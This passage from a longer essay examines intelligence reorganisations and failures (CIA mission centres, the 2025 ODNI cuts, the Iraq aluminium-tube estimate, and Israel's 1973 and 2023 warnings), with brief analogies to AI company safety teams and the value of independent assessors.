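In March 2015 John Brennan, then director of the CIA, extended the Counterterrorist Center's design to most of the agency. Analysts, operators and technical staff would work together in ten mission centres. The CIA lists four by function (counterterrorism, counterintelligence, weapons and counterproliferation, and global issues) and six by region: Africa, East Asia and the Pacific, Europe and Eurasia, the Near East, South and Central Asia, and the Western Hemisphere.

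Brennan (2015), in *Our Agency's Blueprint for the Future*, told staff that a study group had taken suggestions from thousands of employees and looked at practice elsewhere. He argued mainly for integration. According to The Intercept (2015), each centre would have an assistant director accountable for everything the agency did in its field, which addressed the old problem of cases for which everyone was responsible. Lincoln Daily News quotes him as saying that anything going on in the world "falls into one of those buckets".

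Many cases fall under more than one centre. If a group in Yemen tries to obtain a biological weapon, the centres for counterterrorism, weapons and the Near East all have a claim to the case. Three assistant directors are then accountable, and each may assume that another is handling it.

Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA officer, worried instead about long-range analysis. He asked in the Portland Press Herald where Brennan would keep his "intellectual strategic reserve", the people who think about what will happen in two years. Centres, he said, "tend to answer today's mail." An article published by Brookings, a think tank, replies that nothing prevents people in a mission centre from doing long-range analysis. It adds that working beside operators threatens analysts' integrity only where covert action is involved, and that covert action is a small part of the CIA's work. The history of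 the Counterterrorist Center gives Lowenthal a good deal of support, since it took 15 years to get a branch for long-range analysis even though nothing formally prevented it from doing that work.

In a memo published by Common Dreams (2015), a group of intelligence veterans complained that Brennan had consulted only a closed group that included none of the people who had resisted the politicisation of intelligence before the Iraq war. Michael Morell, a former deputy director, supported the plan but expected short-term drawbacks.

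Later directors kept the mission centres but rearranged them. Mike Pompeo added centres for Korea and Iran in 2017. In 2021 William Burns folded those two back into regional centres and created one for China. The mission centres' survival is only weak evidence that the reform worked, but better evidence is hard to find because its successes would mostly be secret.

### The cuts of 2025

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would shrink the office that coordinates the agencies. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that it had nearly 2,000 employees in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and would end up with about 1,300. ODNI (2025) put the reduction at over 40% and the savings at more than $700 million a year. (The staff numbers in Axios give about 35%, so the office was presumably counting from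 a different starting point.)

6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) dissolved three specialised centres and moved their functions into a general directorate and the National Intelligence Council, which produces broad assessments. One centre dealt with foreign influence operations, one with biosecurity and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and one with cyber threats. In its fact sheet, ODNI describes the change as "refocusing" the functions and argues that the office had become bloated and had taken on tasks outside its mandate.

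Gabbard had a reasonable point about duplication, given how many bodies were already analysing terrorism in 2004. A specialist on the National Intelligence Council may also find it easier to get a biological threat into an assessment that the president reads. But there is no longer a head of a centre who can complain when nobody is working on biological threats. The office also sent staff on loan back to their home agencies, and a centre that relies on secondments loses those people's contacts when they leave.

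Gabbard also abolished the External Research Council and the Strategic Futures Group, accusing both of "injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence. The Strategic Futures Group had studied long-term trends, so long-range analysts were again treated as dispensable.

By October 2026 Jay Clayton had taken over the smaller office and was also running the Super Intelligence Force. A unit that combined all the agencies' reporting on cyber threats would now be useful to him. He may not need the old centre if its specialists still work inside the larger bodies. The published figures on staff and savings are not enough to determine whether he does, and a missed warning might not be discovered for years.

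### Secrecy and rivalry

Some of these problems are specific to intelligence work. The CIA analyst who kept quiet in New York believed he had no authority to answer, and the FBI analyst was obeying a marking on a document. Secrecy also kept officials from correcting each other. Plans about al-Qaeda reached the military in a red package that many generals had no clearance to open. An AI company has fewer such barriers. Its chief executive can immediately let a biosecurity analyst read the logs of every product, subject to privacy law and the company's promises to users. But privacy could also become a barrier if staff misunderstand the rules and are too cautious, as the FBI analyst was.

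The rivalry between the CIA and the FBI went back to the 1940s, when the FBI lobbied to keep the new agency out of domestic work. Reorganising either agency internally could not have removed it. A single company also avoids this kind of rivalry, apart from ordinary jealousy between departments. Rivalry between companies is much stronger than it was between the CIA and the FBI, which answered to the same president. If Anthropic bans a hacker who then opens an account with Google, Google's investigators start with no case file unless Anthropic gives them one.

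Most of what went wrong with Mihdhar and with the Center's analysis happened because busy people put off the long paper, passed a case along without checking that anyone had taken it, and marked an urgent request as routine. A safety team sharing one office could easily make the same mistakes, since they don't require secrecy or rivalry.

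## Iraq in 2002 and Israel in 1973 and 2023: specialist error and internal dissent

Before September 2001, several American agencies each knew something about the hijackers, but nobody combined what they knew in time. A year later the agencies pooled their knowledge in a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons and got almost everything wrong. Israel's military intelligence had made an equally serious mistake in 1973, when it failed to foresee an attack by Egypt and Syria. It then set up an office to argue against its own conclusions. The head of that office says he warned four times in September 2023 of a confrontation with Hamas, but the attack of 7 October surprised the army.

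President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong over Iraq. The *Case Study* of Iraq in the commission's 2005 report concludes that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". The centres set up after 9/11 to pool information were not meant to solve that problem.

### The aluminium tubes

The CIA had a centre for analysing foreign weapons, the Weapons Intelligence, Non-Proliferation, and Arms Control Center (WINPAC). In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. American agencies obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad.

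The tubes could have been rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. They could also have been casings for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The answer mattered because, at the end of 2000, the agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the nuclear programme it had run before the 1991 Gulf War.

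| Body | Speciality | View of the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, including WINPAC | Foreign weapons programmes | Most likely for centrifuges |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Intelligence for the military | Most likely for centrifuges |
| National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), US Army | Conventional weapons | Very unlikely to be for rockets |
| Energy Department | Nuclear technology | Usable in centrifuges, but more likely for rockets |
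| Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), State Department | Intelligence for diplomats | Agreed with the Energy Department |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Nuclear inspections | Usable in centrifuges, but probably for rockets |

The CIA's analysts sensibly relied on NGIC's specialists for an opinion about rockets, but NGIC was wrong. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's existing rocket, including the wall thickness that NGIC considered unsuitable. NGIC's two main rocket analysts didn't know the rocket's dimensions. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received its report. The WMD Commission thought the analysts should have looked harder, and noted that NGIC was used to studying Soviet weapons.

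The CIA had a chance to catch the mistake when one of its officers suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

It was harder to judge how well the tubes would work in a centrifuge. At WINPAC's request, the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory tested them and found that they could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run so many. WINPAC replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that the only designs it had managed without much foreign help were older ones with aluminium rotors. The department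 objected that one of those designs had never worked beyond a pilot plant.

WINPAC also hired a contractor to test whether the tubes could withstand the necessary speed. In January 2003 the contractor's results suggested they were too weak. The CIA questioned the method, received corrected figures and concluded that the tubes were strong enough, but the Energy Department did not accept this. The tests could hardly settle the dispute because one side had both commissioned them and judged their validity.

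Experts could reasonably disagree about the centrifuges, but the CIA and the DIA also interpreted weaker evidence to suit their theory. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase had high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise tube. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. CIA and NGIC analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost no evidence could have changed their minds. They had reason to be suspicious, because in 1991 the agencies had discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme.

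After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that the tubes were for rockets and that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. The CIA's analysts came to accept that the tubes were probably for rockets, but by March 2005 the agency had not published a new assessment.

### How the estimate recorded the dissent

In October 2002 the agencies set out their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint judgement. The Energy Department and INR dissented on the tubes, but only INR dissented from the larger conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies that intercept communications and analyse satellite images sided with the CIA and the DIA on the tubes, although centrifuges were not their speciality.

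The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion because of Iraq's other purchases and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The main uranium reports turned out to rest on forged documents. The CIA and the DIA told the commission that they would not have reached the conclusion without the tubes. The agencies therefore agreed for incompatible reasons, which the phrase "most agencies believe" made easy to miss.

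That wording also gave no extra weight to the Department of Energy (DOE), which knew most about nuclear technology. A senior intelligence official said of the process that the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE".

The Energy Department's representative told the commission that nobody had pressured the department, but also that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on any of the assessments. But officials who expect a war can adjust their position in advance without being pressured.

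The estimate was also rushed. On 9 September a senator asked for it to be published within three weeks, though the agencies would normally have taken several months. Their joint committee on nuclear intelligence tried to arrange a meeting about the tubes but never held one in the final weeks. The people who drafted the estimate thought more time would probably not have changed its conclusions but might have made the disagreement clearer. Readers would have read twice that Iraq's nuclear programme was under way again before learning, on page 13, that the agencies knew less about it than they had before the Gulf War.

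The Arms Control Association complained that the process appeared to treat some dissenting views as trivial. Still, the dissenters could put their objections into a document written for senior policymakers, a right many analysts lack. The CIA also told those policymakers that the agencies disagreed. The policymakers could see that the department was in the minority on the tubes, but the estimate did little to explain why this minority deserved more attention than the majority.

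### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose that three assessors answer the same yes-or-no question, that each is wrong 30% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

The majority is therefore wrong 21.6% of the time, a useful improvement. But if all three rely on the same source and the same assumptions, they make the same errors, and the majority is still wrong 30% of the time. The extra assessors would then make everyone more confident without making the answer more accurate. If the assessors share a source in half of all cases and work independently in the rest, the majority is wrong 25.8% of the time.

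The estimate of Iraq's biological weapons relied almost entirely on an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story about mobile laboratories. The Defense Department distributed almost 100 of his reports. Analysts of chemical weapons then became more confident because their colleagues studying biological weapons were confident. The WMD Commission also blamed the exchange of reports between friendly governments for some of the apparent agreement about Iraq. Several countries seemed to confirm each other's findings when they had partly been reading the same material. Three outside evaluators who run the same flawed test on an AI model would also seem to confirm each other's findings.

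Counting votes can also waste expertise. If one assessor is wrong 10% of the time and two others are each wrong 40% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 20.8% of the time, about twice as often as the best assessor alone. A reader who can identify the expert would do better to ask them and ignore the vote. NGIC's official speciality was conventional weapons, so an official speciality isn't enough to identify the expert.

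Warnings of an attack may need a different rule. If three independent assessors each miss 30% of attacks, and any one of them can put an army on alert, the army will miss only the 2.7% of attacks that all three miss. But if each assessor also raises a false alarm in 30% of quiet weeks, at least one will do so in 65.7% of those weeks. The army would spend most of the year on alert, and its commanders would soon start ignoring the warnings.

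*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applies the economics of organisations to the questions raised by the 9/11 and WMD commissions. Comparing the two cases shows a difficult trade-off in pooling information, which makes it more likely that someone will connect two reports about the same terrorist but also spreads a fabricator's story faster. Keeping separate groups of analysts costs more, and in a year without a disaster a budget officer may see only two offices doing the same work. The benefit comes from their independence, so having them share a database and a set of assumptions to save money could remove most of that benefit.

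### What the commission recommended

The WMD Commission's *Analysis*, a later chapter of the same report, recommended keeping the analytic units of the 15 intelligence organisations separate, so that they would compete and develop different specialities. It also proposed a "mission manager" for each high-priority subject. The manager would know where the experts were, get the agencies to explain their disagreements and present the competing views to policymakers, but would do little analysis. A manager for Iraq's weapons could have told the White House that the Energy Department accepted the conclusion about the nuclear programme but rejected the CIA's main evidence for it.

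The commission admitted that a manager with strong opinions might suppress competition instead of encouraging it. It preferred to take that risk because nobody at the time was responsible for getting the answer right on the most pressing subjects.

The commission also supported formal groups that would argue the contrary case and be "licensed to be troublesome". It insisted that these groups should sometimes argue that a danger was smaller than everyone thought, since a contrarian who always predicts something worse would not have helped with Iraq. It considered such groups only part of the solution. An analyst who tests alternative explanations from the start may ask for the dimensions of the Italian rocket, but a critic who sees only the finished paper may not notice that they are missing.

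Finally, it proposed a unit for long-term research. Analysts were rewarded for the number of papers they finished and spent their time on current events, much like analysts at the Counterterrorist Center before 2001.

### One dominant assessor in 1973

Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence, known as Aman, is part of the army, but it also analyses foreign politics, economies and technology, and prepares the national assessment for the prime minister. In 1973 no other Israeli body could seriously compete with it. Aman's analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis still call this belief the *conceptzia*, "the conception".

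Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv (INSS, 2025) lists the war among cases in which analysts had reliable warning but misinterpreted it.

Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The reforms that followed gave Aman several competitors. The army's regional commands began to produce their own assessments, and the government set up analysis departments in the foreign ministry, the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) and the Shin Bet (the internal security service). Kuperwasser, who ran Aman's research division until 2006, describes this arrangement in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). He writes that only Aman can provide a complete picture, because the other services mainly run operations.

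The competing agencies were less independent than they looked. Aman controlled units that collected signals and images, and it supplied much of the Shin Bet's information, so a source that misled Aman could also mislead the Shin Bet.

The commission also wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser to coordinate the services and present a single opinion. The services opposed this and made clear they would isolate anyone who took the post. The prime ministers didn't want an adviser between them and the services either, and a few attempts to create the post soon failed. An adviser might have spotted a disagreement that a busy prime minister would miss. But having to present a single opinion could also have hidden that disagreement, as the phrase "most agencies believe" did in the American estimate.

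### The unit that argues the opposite

In 1974 Aman created a review department to check and contradict its other branches' assessments, according to Al Majalla. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true".

Kuperwasser describes its staff as experienced officers whom the other analysts respected. They criticised assessments and wrote papers about bad outcomes that the army considered unlikely. Their memos went straight to the head of Aman and all major decision-makers, so the research division could not block criticism of its own work. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo without fear of criticism from senior officers.

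Few analysts wrote these memos. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already have included their views. Junior analysts may also have doubted his promise, because a senior officer can remember an unwelcome memo without ever criticising it. Having run the division that the memos would have challenged may have made Kuperwasser too optimistic about them.

Three former insiders published a history of the review department in 2023. *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of the book for INSS, explains that the department exists to unsettle people, which strains its relations with the analysts it criticises. If it covers everything, they find it superficial, but if it concentrates on a few subjects, it misses the rest. It is tiny compared with the organisation it reviews, and new technology has widened the gap. Its influence depends heavily on whether the head of Aman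 trusts its chief. Similar efforts in the Mossad and the Shin Bet failed.

The department also has a credibility problem. If the research division is right nine times in ten, a critic who opposes every assessment will be wrong nine times in ten, and readers will come to expect the critic to be wrong. The book judges the department by whether it makes analysts state and defend their assumptions, whatever the outcome. That is a fair standard for routine assessments, but it doesn't help a general decide what to do when the critic predicts a war.

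### The warnings of 2023

In September 2023 the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit did predict a confrontation. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises a Channel 12 report about a letter he wrote on 3 December. In it he said that he had written to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoken at an annual strategy meeting on the 26th, and repeated his argument to the head of Aman the next day. By December he had every reason to show that he had been right, but he gave exact dates and said that his notes had gone to many people, who could have contradicted him.

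The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. He was right about the danger, but the argument Channel 12 reported was political and gave no details of a plan, so a reader could have agreed with him and still prepared for rockets rather than a ground attack.

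Junior staff had much more specific evidence. In early July a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, described large Hamas exercises in detail, according to internal messages that Channel 12 obtained and Business Insider reported. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) recounts an emailed warning from a Sergeant V, who may be the same person. A lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario sounded imaginary.

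Other members of Unit 8200 say they alerted senior officers to a report that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Lawfare notes that Hamas took 251. Soldiers who watched the Gaza border saw fighters practise blowing up a mock fence. The Conversation cites a *Financial Times* report that border guards also sent a classified warning to the southern command's top intelligence officer a few weeks before the attack, after seeing a senior Hamas commander supervise rehearsals for taking hostages.

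Israeli intelligence had a Hamas plan for a mass invasion. Several intelligence officials read it but doubted that Hamas could carry it out, and nobody passed it to the chief of staff, the defence minister or the prime minister, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that a classified army investigation found that Shlomi Binder, who ran the army's Operations Division, had never been briefed on the plan.

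So Israel's leaders received a general warning from the official critic, but not the detailed plan that would have made the warning harder to dismiss. It is unclear whether the critic had seen the plan himself. With the plan and the reports of the exercises, he could have explained both why Hamas might attack and how.

On the night before the attack, officers discussed unusual activity in Gaza and agreed that the likelihood of an attack in the next few hours was "very low, almost zero", according to Israel Hayom (2026). An Aman investigation later found that analysts had taken the activity for an exercise or a response to a possible Israeli operation. They looked for more information, but what was happening remained unclear to them. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* adds that the head of Aman knew of the signs but did not join the nighttime assessment,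 and that nobody told the air force commander.

Unit 8200 mostly tracked Hamas's senior leaders and deliberately did not monitor its lower-ranking commanders. This made sense if only the leaders' intentions mattered, but it meant the unit collected less of the evidence that might have shown that assumption was wrong. In 2002 the CIA turned down the rocket specifications for much the same reason.

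The Cipher Brief calls the belief about Hamas an "article of faith" among policymakers and senior defence officials. Hanauer and Connell think Israel could have significantly contained the conflict if its leaders had paid more attention to the warnings. That seems likely, given how specific some of them were. But many of these accounts come from leaks or from people with a reputation to protect, and judging the officers fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings had come to nothing. Roll (2025) reports in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* that the army published the findings of its own review in February 2025, but that review was not independent.

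### Three remedies

A second assessor helps when the first might misread the evidence and the second has different evidence or expertise. The Energy Department met that condition on the tubes, but the Shin Bet met it less well whenever it relied on Aman's information. A second assessor can also give decision-makers an alternative answer when they distrust the first.

A standing critic is cheaper and can review many subjects, but usually works from the same files as everyone else. The critic can point out that nobody has checked a rocket's dimensions or that two reports come from one informant, but needs access to raw reports and enough staff to read them to do this well. Israel's critic had little chance of reviewing everything Unit 8200 collected.

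A right of access allows an analyst to take a warning past superiors who reject it. Internal auditors who report to a company's board have this right, and Israel's review department had it too, but the sergeant's warning apparently did not get past the lieutenant colonel. Access matters most when people in the middle have a reason to withhold information. According to a summary by SIOE, a society for organisational economics, a later survey by Garicano and Luis Rayo describes how subordinates avoid leaving a paper trail so that their superiors can plausibly deny knowledge. Intelligence insiders gave this as a reason for the failures over Iraq. The WMD Commission mainly blamed poor analysis and management, but it also found that serious doubts about Curveball did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations.

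The political scientist Richard Betts thinks no reorganisation can prevent such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that the evidence will always be ambiguous, that reforms lose their effect over time, and that leaders' psychology contributes more to the worst failures than analysts' oversights do. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and reject it. Betts considers devil's advocates and competing assessors either impractical, because leaders have too little time to hear them all, or a source of new problems.

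The four warnings of September 2023 fit his argument well, since they reached the leaders and apparently changed nothing. The tubes fit it less well, because that mistake began with specialists who lacked a published measurement, and an organisation can require someone to check measurements. Although some failures are inevitable, some arrangements are still better than others. In the example of the three assessors, independence prevents more than a quarter of the errors.

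Israel has not tested the more ambitious reforms. According to Roll, it failed to make far-reaching changes after earlier mistakes because people inside the institutions resisted change and senior politicians lacked resolve. He also credits the existing institutions with remarkable operational successes since late 2023, which will make them harder to change.

Betts's point about time is a serious objection to a right of access, because a prime minister can't hear from every sergeant. The right could be limited to cases where the specialists on a subject reject the main evidence for a conclusion, and the person who overrules them could be required to give written reasons. The Energy Department's nuclear experts would have qualified. The sergeant would still have needed someone senior to take up her warning, which the review department could have done if it had received her email.
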